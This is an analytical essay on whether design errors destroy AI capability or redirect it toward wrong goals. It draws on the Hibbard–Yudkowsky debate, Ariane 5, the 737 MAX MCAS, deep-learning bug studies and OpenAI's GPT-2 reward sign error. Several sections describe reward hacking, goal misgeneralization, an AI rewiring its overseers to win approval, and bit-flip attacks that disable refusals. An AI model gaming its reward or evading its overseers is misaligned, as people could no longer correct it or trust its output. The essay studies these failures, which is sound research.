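# Do design errors usually destroy capability or redirect it toward wrong goals?

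## The question and the two intuitions behind it

A design error is any mistake that the makers of a system build into it. The mistake may be in the working parts, in what the makers tell or reward the system to achieve, or in the examples they train it on. Engineers mostly expect such mistakes to cause plain failure, such as a program that crashes or an engine that won't start. Much of the worry about artificial intelligence rests on a different expectation, that some mistakes will leave a system working very well toward the wrong goal. A computer program with one mistyped character usually won't run at all, so why would a mistake in an AI leave it skilled but pursuing the wrong goal?

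The effects of typing mistakes, at least, can be measured. In *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing* (2012), Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas took short programs for 14 tasks in ten programming languages and ran 261,667 tests, each with one random change to a program. About a third of the altered programs passed the compiler or syntax check, which rejects code a machine cannot parse. Of all the altered programs, only 23% ran to the end: 7% gave exactly the right output, and 16% gave a wrong answer without any warning.

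Results varied widely around these averages. When the change replaced a single character with a random one, fewer than 10% of programs ran to the end and under 5% gave wrong output, which fits everyday experience with typos. When the change raised or lowered a whole number by one, 97% compiled and 60% gave wrong output. A number that is off by one is still valid, so the compiler has no error to catch. Results also differed by language, with altered PHP programs giving wrong output 36% of the time, compared with 8% for C++.

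So some typing mistakes break a program and others don't. But a wrong answer alone isn't what people worry about in AI. One of the tasks was evaluating a polynomial. If the altered number is a coefficient, the program correctly evaluates a different polynomial. Another altered program might print garbage. Spinellis and colleagues counted both as wrong output, but the first program's capability has been redirected, while the second's has been destroyed.

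### Four outcomes and three places for an error

An error can have no effect, as in the programs that still gave the right output. It can leave a system degraded, so that it still does the intended task, but worse. Spinellis and colleagues mention a case from Project Mercury, the early American crewed spaceflight programme, in which a period in place of a comma in working Fortran code made the results too inaccurate for longer orbital missions. An error can also leave a system broken, unable to do any task well. Or it can leave the system redirected, with its skills intact but serving an outcome that its makers did not intend.

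It can be hard to tell from a single incident whether a design error has destroyed a system's capability or redirected it toward a wrong goal. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, describes a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret its camera picture. Or every soldier in its training data may have worn a hat and every civilian gone bareheaded, so it learned to shoot people in hats, and this child was wearing one. The two failures can be distinguished over many cases, because a drone that cannot aim misses in all directions, while one that targets hats hits people wearing them, and hits more of them as its aim improves.

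A commenter under the post asked why any deviation from ideal behaviour, including ordinary buggy code, shouldn't count as misalignment. The objection is fair, and the word "redirected" is justified only when there is evidence that a system skilfully and consistently produces one unintended outcome. The word "goal" requires the same evidence. Here it means the outcome that best explains a system's behaviour, with no claim about inner desires.

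A machinery error is a mistake in a system's code, hardware, or neural network weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. A specification error is a mistake in what the makers tell or reward the system to achieve. Specification errors often start with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the makers want, such as smiles for happiness. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a reward or test but fails at what that reward or test was meant to measure. The drone's error with the hats is neither kind, because nobody specified a wrong target. The training data fitted two targets and left it ambiguous which one the drone would learn. Such ambiguity is harmless until there is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later.

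The makers of modern AI write little of its behaviour by hand and instead train it. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for example by playing a game of chess, and the makers' scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. This procedure doesn't need to include the reason for the reward. The makers may reward smiles because they care about happiness, but the algorithm receives only the smile count.

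### Why a badly aimed AI might simply not work

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very powerful machines safe. Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their source of reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this proposal as a cautionary example in a book chapter that circulated in draft in 2006 and was published in 2008. If the learned recogniser also counted a tiny drawing of a smiley as a smile, a superintelligence rewarded by it might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

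Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought this scenario was drama. He argued that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face, yet the scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to make that distinction. In an email of June 15, 2006, he asked Yudkowsky to choose whether reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. An unintelligent machine would not be a threat, and Hibbard saw no reason why an intelligent one would fail specifically at recognising people.

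Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned this complaint into a general argument. The nanny is an imagined AI, programmed to maximise human pleasure, that puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. Loosemore reasons that an AI able to outwit humanity would know that its abstract concepts have blurry edges, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probability estimates can be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of time and memory. Yet the nanny story works only if the AI treats its conclusion as beyond question even while its engineers explain that a design error produced it. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and holds that no coherent system could combine it with the knowledge of its own fallibility.

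Loosemore makes two different predictions about what would happen instead. In one passage, the system would "promptly blow a logical fuse", meaning it would be broken. In the conclusion, it would detect the fault and rewrite itself into something safer. Self-repair would be a fifth outcome, which no altered program in the typing experiment had any means of achieving.

Loosemore also blames the doomsday stories on one kind of architecture, a logical one in which an explicit goal statement and a number to maximise govern everything, so one bad line can misdirect the whole machine. In the alternative, a very large number of weak constraints settle on an answer together, so a single mistake shouldn't determine the result. Loosemore says human minds are of this second type, which therefore has about seven billion working examples, while the logical type has produced no general intelligence.

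Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, reaches a similar conclusion from engineering practice. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he argued that engineers develop a system's goals and capabilities together, rather than adding a goal to a finished general intelligence. For example, a cleaning robot might be rewarded only for the dust it removes. If it shreds the cushions in early trials to get at the dust, its makers will conclude that the robot doesn't work yet and keep changing the reward until it does. On this view, a system with badly chosen goals mostly never becomes capable.

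### Why it might work all too well

In an email replying to Hibbard on June 6, 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody hands the AI its code to review and reject if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." He also argued that more computing power would not help, since even a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same lesson from the same examples. In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky describes the opposite view as belief in a ghost in the machine, an inner judge with decent values of its own who reads the instructions and corrects them.

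Yudkowsky granted that any superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human face. The two pictures are easy to tell apart because their pixels differ, but nothing in the picture of the smiley determines whether it should be grouped with smiling people. In the 2008 post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the possible ways to group images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept is a rule that labels every possible image "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After a million labelled images, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) concepts still fit the data perfectly.

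The argument doesn't really need numbers that large. Two surviving concepts would be enough if one of them included smileys. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to settle on some patterns over others, determines which of the surviving concepts it learns, and we can't tell from their number whether that bias will lead to a wrong one. Many networks do generalise the way their makers hoped. The figures show that the data cannot guarantee the right target, but they don't show that training will usually produce a wrong one.

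The post also retells a well-known story about the US Army, with the warning that it may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 held-out photos correctly. The Pentagon soon returned the network because it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the empty forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

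Whether or not the story is true, it shows how a system with the wrong aim can look like one that lacks capability. To the Pentagon, the network seemed broken because its answers were no better than guesses. Only someone who thought to consider cloud cover could see that it was excellent at detecting the weather. Some systems that their makers dismiss as not working may therefore have been redirected without anyone noticing, and any count of broken systems will include them.

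*Magical Categories* then supposes that the recogniser does cover exactly the human smiles it should. The AI would still appear to work during what the post calls its childhood, when it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. The trouble would start once it had the power to produce them some other way. This case is hard for Garfinkel's argument because the engineers did develop goal and capability side by side, and every trial went well, since the right goal and the wrong one led to the same actions. A similar failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, can occur without superintelligence. A system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Garfinkel's argument holds for errors that show up in trials. How much it covers beyond that depends on how closely the trials resemble later use.

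The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a catastrophic failure presupposes a great deal of success, because only a project that got very many things right could build a machine powerful enough to cause one. This is true, but it only rules out broken machines as a source of catastrophe and does not show how common they are. There could be a thousand failed projects for every dangerous one. It also does not follow that a powerful machine must have a steady aim, a claim rejected by the "hot mess" theory, which holds that smarter systems behave less coherently.

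### Understanding what the makers meant

Much of the dispute is over whether a system that understood what its makers meant would also act on it, as Hibbard and Loosemore infer. People can understand an intention without acting on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what the legislature intended by a deduction and use the loophole anyway, because the adviser works for the client.

In Loosemore's nanny example, an AI that knows its reasoning is fallible has grounds to double-check whether the drip produces whatever its reward measures. The engineers' protests are excellent evidence of what the engineers want, but they count against the plan only if the AI's target refers in some way to what the engineers want. Without that link, the AI can be in conflict with its makers and still be perfectly coherent, so it has no internal contradiction to detect.

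Hibbard was still right about recognition. Current language models can easily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. But evidence that a system can recognise this difference doesn't show whether the knowledge governs what it does.

Hibbard's own account of reinforcement learning also suggests redirection. *Reply to AIRisk* describes it as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and notes that Yudkowsky makes the same separation. If the two are separate, a mistake in the motives can leave the means intact, so that the AI remains capable but pursues the wrong goals. In the 2001 proposal, the ability to recognise happiness was a fixed part of the motives. By 2006 Hibbard had repudiated this hard-wiring and wanted the AI to keep learning to recognise happiness from human agreement.

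Loosemore makes a stronger argument than the one about incoherence. The makers can supply the missing link themselves by adding what Loosemore calls checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky calls this an extremely good idea but objects that an AI that aims to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replies that an AI required to ask before acting would also have to ask before the rewiring. Loosemore's longer essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that Yudkowsky has ranked efficiency above every other directive without saying so. Makers could rank it lower, and developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems.

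Loosemore seems to be right about that scenario. "Ask before acting" and "maximise approval" are different instructions, and only an AI with the second gains anything by tampering with the people who approve. But someone still has to give the AI the right instruction, and in a trained system that happens through rewards and examples. Rewarding a system whenever the programmers say yes is easy, but it is much harder to reward it only when they say yes freely and with a full understanding of the plan. Hibbard's revised proposal has the same difficulty. *Magical Categories* argues that the AI it describes would end up mass-producing things that resemble programmers saying yes. A check is part of the specification, so it can contain errors like any other part. If it works, a system that would have been redirected toward a wrong goal stops and asks instead.

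The appeal to many weak constraints deserves a similar verdict. Many constraints will outweigh a few bad ones if the bad ones go wrong independently, but one skewed set of training examples can bias thousands of them in the same direction. The imaginary drone went after hats because everything it learned about soldiers came from pictures of soldiers in hats, not because of a single faulty line.

### What "usually" could mean

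Whether design errors usually destroy capability or redirect it depends on which errors we count. One option is to count every error that makers make, including those they fix within a minute. In the typing experiment, 77% of changes stopped the program before it finished and 16% gave wrong output, so by this count errors destroy capability much more often than they redirect it, even if all wrong output counts as redirection.

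Another reading of the question counts only the errors that survive testing. If running to the end without a crash counts as passing, then 70% of the programs that passed gave wrong output. This figure describes the same changes with a different denominator. Better tests would change it again, and they might not catch both kinds of error equally. A system that can't do anything fails almost any test, while a redirected system fails only tests in which the intended goal and the actual one call for different actions.

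Testing can reverse which kind of error appears more common, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that out of 100,000 errors, 90,000 break the system, 2,000 redirect it, and the rest do little or nothing. If testing catches 99.9% of the breakages and half of the redirections, 90 broken systems and 1,000 redirected ones get through. Someone who sees every error will correctly report that breakage is far more common than redirection, while someone who sees only the systems that pass testing will correctly report the opposite. Garfinkel in effect argues that testing catches most redirections too, whereas in Yudkowsky's childhood scenario it catches none.

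The remaining way to read the question is to weigh errors by the harm they do. A program that doesn't compile wastes a few minutes of its author's time. Spinellis and colleagues reason that an error does more damage the later anyone catches it, and an error that leaves a system skilled and plausible is likely to be caught late. A very small share of redirected systems could then account for most of the damage. But redirection doesn't always do more harm than lost capability. A pacemaker that stops has lost its capability and kills its owner, while a chess program that has learned to lose quickly is redirected and harms nobody.

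## Ariane 5, the Boeing 737 MAX and the record of software faults

The typing experiment scored each altered program as a whole. In a larger machine, one part can stop working while the parts that depend on it keep running. This happened in the 1996 Ariane 5 launch and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and investigators have published detailed reports on both cases.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

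The first Ariane 5, a European heavy rocket, lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds later it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number too big for the space reserved for it.

The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference unit, a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. This unit sent angles and speeds to the main on-board computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to steer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran alongside it as a backup, and the main computer would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

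The units' software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 the engineers kept it running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it. The Board presumes the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

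More than half a minute into the flight, both units were still calculating a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picks up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 did, so the value overflowed. The programmers had identified seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80% and partly because they had reasoned, wrongly in this case, that the values could never get that large.

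The rest took about two seconds:

1. The backup unit hit the error first. As its specification required, it reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor.
2. The active unit was running the same code on the same flight. It hit the same error within about a tenth of a second and shut down too.
3. The main computer had no working backup to switch to. It kept reading the output of the active unit, which now included a diagnostic bit pattern in place of flight data.
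4. The main computer treated this pattern as flight data and ordered the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine to swivel as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The reference units clearly lost capability. They could not restart, because working out the rocket's orientation from scratch in mid-flight is too difficult. The main computer had nothing wrong with it and could still steer, but it steered hard using a bit pattern that did not describe the flight. The computer was misdirected, but the rocket as a whole was broken rather than redirected toward another goal. The bit pattern was arbitrary, and two seconds of violent steering don't show a system skilfully bringing about some other outcome.

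The unprotected conversion was a machinery error, but the Board holds that it would not have lost the mission on its own. The rule that a processor must shut down after any exception was a specification error, which came from a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip in one unit burns out, it makes sense to switch that unit off and use the other. But when both units contain the same mistake, the rule shuts down both, and here it did so because of an error in a calculation that no longer served any purpose. The Board points out that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

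Engineers often design a part to stop when something goes wrong, because stopping seems safer than sending out wrong numbers. Ariane 5 was lost because a part stopped in this way after an error that would otherwise have been harmless.

### MCAS and the false angle of attack

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

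MCAS acts on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to give the pilots a better feel on the controls at high angles and to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, describes how it worked at the time:

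1. A vane on each side of the fuselage turns with the airflow and measures the angle of attack. MCAS ran on one of two flight control computers, which took turns from flight to flight, and it used only the vane on that computer's side.
2. The computer compared the reading with a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.
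4. Normally the true angle of attack then fell, the vane turned, and the reading dropped. Once it was low enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. MCAS then waited five seconds and checked the reading again. If it was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

On the Lion Air flight, the left vane gave a false reading. At one point the flight recorder showed the left angle at 18 degrees and the right at minus 3. Lowering the nose reduced the true angle of attack, but the left reading stayed above the threshold, so the system never reached step 4 and kept returning to step 3.

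MCAS first activated the second the flaps finished retracting. It then activated about 25 times in six and a half minutes. Almost every time, the captain interrupted it and trimmed the nose back up, which kept the stabilizer mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. Then the captain handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed the nose back up for shorter periods. In under a minute, the stabilizer setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and soon the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

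On other 737s, pulling back on the column blocks any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS was meant to push the nose down when a pilot might be pulling it up, so Boeing disabled this block while MCAS was active. The aircraft was also supposed to warn pilots when the two vanes disagreed. Because of a separate software mistake, this warning worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in a 2020 update.

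Investigators disagree about why the angle-of-attack reading was false in the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, found that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and objected that the Ethiopian final report left out the NTSB's evidence for this. The summary by the French agency BEA, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, also lists inappropriate crew actions. But all of these accounts include the false reading and the MCAS commands it caused.

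### Why a controller with a wrong input stays effective

MCAS, like a thermostat, is a feedback controller. It measures something, compares it with a limit or target, acts to reduce the difference, and measures again. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but its thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, the house will settle at 25. If someone then opens a window, the heating will work harder to bring the house back to 25, just as it would have brought it back to 20 with an accurate thermometer.

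Let *a* be the true angle of attack, *b* the sensor's error and *L* the limit. The controller receives *a* + *b* and acts until that sum is below *L*, which means until *a* is below *L* − *b*. If *L* were 10 degrees (an invented figure) and *b* were 21 degrees, the gap between the two Lion Air vanes, the controller would keep pushing until the true angle was below minus 11 degrees. The error moves the target without weakening the motor, and feedback still cancels out interference. On the Lion Air flight, the interference came from the captain, and MCAS pushed again after each of his corrections.

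If the stabilizer's motor had burned out, MCAS would have been harmless. If the vane's reading had jumped about at random, MCAS would have switched on and off erratically, without pushing in one direction for long. A vane stuck at a high value is worse than one that reads too high by a fixed amount, because no movement of the aircraft can bring the reading down, so MCAS keeps moving the stabilizer until it reaches its stop or something else intervenes.

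So MCAS meets the test for "redirected", because it reliably produced one outcome that its makers didn't intend, and did so with its full ability. The design errors were relying on a single vane and letting the nose-down command repeat without limit. Both were in the specification, which the software followed. The bird, if there was one, was not a design error.

MCAS is limited evidence about more capable systems, because it could only turn one motor and had no other information that might have exposed the false reading. Whether the case counts as breakage or redirection also depends on which system we look at, since the vane was broken, MCAS was redirected, and the aircraft was destroyed.

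### What researchers count when they count bugs

Two accidents are too few to show how often design errors redirect capability rather than destroy it. Researchers have sorted hundreds of bugs in machine-learning software by symptom, but they chose the categories to help programmers, and none of the categories corresponds to redirected capability.

*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) examined 970 bugs in programs that use any of five deep-learning libraries. Of these, 415 came from posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 555 from corrections on the code-sharing site GitHub. On Stack Overflow, over 66% of the bugs made the program crash. Another 12% caused "incorrect functionality", meaning that the program did something unexpected without an error message. Between 8% and 31%, depending on the library,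 caused "bad performance", which here means that the program trained an inaccurate model.

The GitHub figures vary much more between libraries. Crashes made up 92% of the bugs for TensorFlow and 16% for Torch, while 59% of the Theano bugs caused incorrect functionality. With only 100 corrections per library, some of this variation could be chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 66% figure holds generally.

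Later studies looked at the libraries themselves. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022) covers 1,000 bugs in four frameworks, the large shared code bases on which developers build neural networks. Two 2025 papers cover software for language models. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) examines 313 bug fixes made in 2024 to Transformers, a widely used model library, and vLLM, an inference engine, which is software that runs a finished model. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) sorts 929 bug reports from five such engines, including vLLM.

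| Study | Sample | Crash | Wrong behaviour or output without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 415 bugs from Stack Overflow | over 66% | 12% |
| *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* | 1,000 framework bugs | 51% | 24% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Transformers | 230 bug fixes | 57% | 37% |
| Jiang and colleagues, vLLM | 83 bug fixes | 47% | 43% |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 inference-engine bugs | 65% | 13% |

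The remaining bugs include failed installations, freezes, missing features and excessive use of time or memory. The newer studies use "poor performance" to mean excessive use of time or memory, not inaccurate models, so the label can't be compared with the one from 2019. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied 308 bugs in software that trains and runs models on many processors at once, and also found that crashes were most common, followed by incorrect functionality.

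Crashes are the largest category in every row of the table, but the share of wrong output varies from 12% to 43%. Some of the variation comes from which bugs each team counted. Liu and colleagues included bugs that occur while someone is installing an engine, and 97% of those were crashes. Among the 664 bugs that occurred while a model was running, the share of crashes falls to 55% and the share of unexpected output rises to 18%. Liu and colleagues also started from user reports, while Jiang and colleagues started from developers' corrections, which include bugs that no user reported.

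The results differ again for bugs that developers consider urgent. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) studies torch.compile, a tool that rewrites a model's code to make it run faster. Over one year, 19.2% of the high-priority issues in PyTorch, the framework that includes torch.compile, involved the tool producing wrong results without warning, while 19.57% involved crashes. One such silent bug kept a language model called OLMo from training properly.

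### What wrong output looks like

Like the typing experiment, most bug studies count redirected programs together with programs that print garbage, but Liu and colleagues sorted 102 bugs in which an engine returned unexpected text by what was wrong with the output. In 37 of them the text was full of garbled characters, in 20 it was meaningless, and in 13 it repeated the same string. These three groups make up 69% of the cases. In another 17, the output changed between engines or settings when it should have stayed the same, and in 15 it was far too short or never stopped.

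None of these categories describes a model that writes sensible text in pursuit of the wrong aim. This is partly because the bugs were in inference engines, which only run the model's calculations. A bug there corrupts the calculations at some arbitrary point, which is unlikely to produce a coherent plan. Users may also have failed to report such bugs, because someone who received fluent but subtly slanted answers would probably blame the model rather than the engine.

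Bugs in training code have more opportunity to change what a model learns. Yu and colleagues describe one in Colossal-AI, a training framework, that kept loading the same prompts instead of new ones. Training continued on the wrong examples without any error message. A reversed sign in OpenAI's training code for GPT-2 did redirect the model. But a count of symptoms would list both bugs under "incorrect functionality", together with bugs that produce garbled text.

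The 12% to 43% in the table is therefore an upper limit on the share of those bugs that redirected capability toward wrong goals, and the true share is probably far lower.

### Damage to the network itself

The bugs above are in the code around a network, but faults can also damage its weights. In an extreme case, described in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), a team from Apple and the University of Notre Dame deleted a single weight from Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion of them, and the model could no longer write meaningful text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Deleting 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

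So a trained network can lose thousands of weights and work much as before, yet stop working when it loses one particular weight. Neither kind of damage gave the model a new goal.

Damage from faulty hardware is less selective. Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines gave wrong results without signalling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on healthy machines with ones trained on machines known to have such faults. The disturbances were mostly small, but the models trained on faulty machines ended up with different weights, and in some runs the training error suddenly jumped. Different weights don't imply different behaviour, since many settings of a network's weights work about equally well.

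Damage can redirect a model if someone chooses the damage carefully. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson and colleagues searched language models' weights for individual bits, the ones and zeros that encode each number, that they could flip to disable refusals. Flipping 5 to 25 bits got models with billions of weights to answer harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. A random fault would almost never hit the same bits.

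This suggests why MCAS was redirected when most damaged software is not. A single input determined which way MCAS pushed, and the fault happened to be in that input. Most places where an error can occur in a large program or network have no such influence over its aim. This explanation is plausible but has not been measured, because nobody has surveyed how many places in a typical system do have that influence.

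### Which errors survive to be counted

All the bugs in these studies had survived at least one round of checking, since a programmer whose new code crashes will usually fix it before anyone else sees it. If such checking catches breakages more easily than errors that redirect a program toward a wrong goal, it can reverse which kind appears more common, as in the earlier example with invented numbers.

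Crashes are easier to catch than wrong answers. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that a tester can detect a crash from its error message and a freeze with a timer, whatever the program was supposed to do. To detect a wrong answer, the tester needs to know the right one, and there is no general method for finding it. In the 2026 study of the PyTorch compiler, five of the best automatic testing techniques missed an entire class of bugs in how the compiler handles a model's graph of operations.

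Wrong results are also hard to trace after release. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, read 1,168 resolved bug reports about Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible bugs that caused wrong behaviour with no crash, freeze or error message. They note that users who get strange results tend to suspect their own code first. If so, the count probably misses bugs that users blamed on their own code and never reported.

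But one result from Jiang and colleagues complicates the argument. Transformers' automatic tests caught only 14 of the library's 230 bugs when the bugs first entered the code. About 130 of the 230 caused crashes, so even if all 14 caught bugs were among them, the tests missed at least about 116 crash bugs, or roughly nine in ten.

To find out why, Jiang and colleagues examined 139 of the bugs. In 32% of cases no test ran the faulty function, and in 42% the tests ran it but not under the conditions that triggered the bug. Tests with either gap would miss a crash as easily as a wrong answer. In the remaining 26%, a test triggered the bug but didn't detect the wrong result. For example, one test checked that a resized table of word representations had the right dimensions, but not that it had kept the scaling factor the model needed.

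So the tests on that library were a weak filter for both kinds of error. Crashes may still be filtered out more thoroughly at other stages, either on the programmer's own machine or when the first users run into them. Users report many of the crashes they find, but the ones programmers catch themselves leave almost no bug reports. Tambon and colleagues say that many bugs never reach a released version but give no number, and none of these studies counts the mistakes that programmers correct before sharing their code. Random typing errors are the nearest substitute, but Tambon and colleagues warn that artificial errors may not resemble the ones people really make. It is therefore reasonable to argue that testing removes breakages first, but the size of the effect is unknown.

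The errors that remain after testing also may not be mostly redirections, since an error can destroy a capability without any warning. In one of the Keras bugs, a user trained a small network to 100% accuracy, saved it and loaded it again. Its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, with no error message. Testing misses errors that the testers didn't look for, including silent failures, small losses of accuracy and wrong goals.

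An obvious failure can also escape testing if nobody runs the system under the conditions that cause it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board writes that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". Any ground test that fed a reference unit the motions of an Ariane 5 flight would have revealed the overflow. The engineers simulated the complete flight many times, but they replaced both reference units with software stand-ins that did not contain the error.

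## The sign error in OpenAI's GPT-2 training

In 2019 OpenAI made a coding mistake in one of the few parts of the code that determine a system's goal. Its researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books with cheerful text. By the end of training, the model continued every passage with sexually explicit text in fluent English.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the episode in a single paragraph. A rewrite of the code had reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people liked least. Raters had instructions to score explicit content very low, so the model "quickly learned to output only content of this form", however innocent the starting passage.

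The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which a worker can pull to stop the assembly line. Such a safeguard would have let any of the raters halt the run.

### How the training worked

The cheerful-writing task had four steps:

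1. GPT-2, after some extra training on books, wrote four continuations of a passage.
2. Labelers hired through the company Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" of the four. They were not to pick an explicit or offensive one, even if it was cheerful.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned from about 5,000 of these choices to give any continuation a score. The score was higher for text that labelers were more likely to pick.
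4. Reinforcement learning adjusted a copy of GPT-2 to write continuations with higher scores, over two million attempts.

Without the bug, this worked well. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

Step 4 has a weakness, though, because the reward model learns from text that GPT-2 would plausibly write, and its scores for anything very different are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the human ratings with a program that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. They then trained GPT-2 to raise that program's score, with no other constraint on its output. The model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after a love scene, an argument about clothes and a conversation about an exploded aircraft. The program rated this output 99.97% positive. When they added a bonus for varied output,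 the model's text became more varied but was still gibberish.

Even a perfect scoring program would not fully solve this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model trained only to maximise a score does best by always writing the single highest-scoring text. If the scoring program were perfect, that text would be good, but the model would have lost the ability to write anything else.

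The gibberish model is hard to classify as either broken or redirected. It earned very high scores from the scoring program, but it did so by repeating one string, which takes no writing skill, and it had lost its command of English. The training algorithm was still capable, since it had searched effectively for output that the scoring program wrongly rated highly.

### The KL penalty

To prevent this collapse, Ziegler and colleagues charged the model for drifting away from the GPT-2 it started as. The quantity they trained it to maximise was

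R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here *x* is the passage, *y* is a continuation, and *r* is the reward model's score for *y*. The starting model writes *y* after *x* with probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training does so with probability π(y|x). The logarithm is natural, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

If training has made a continuation ten times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3 and the penalty is about 2.3β. If its probability hasn't changed, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero. The average of this logarithm over everything the trained model writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, so researchers call this a KL penalty.

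The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only how cheerful a continuation was.

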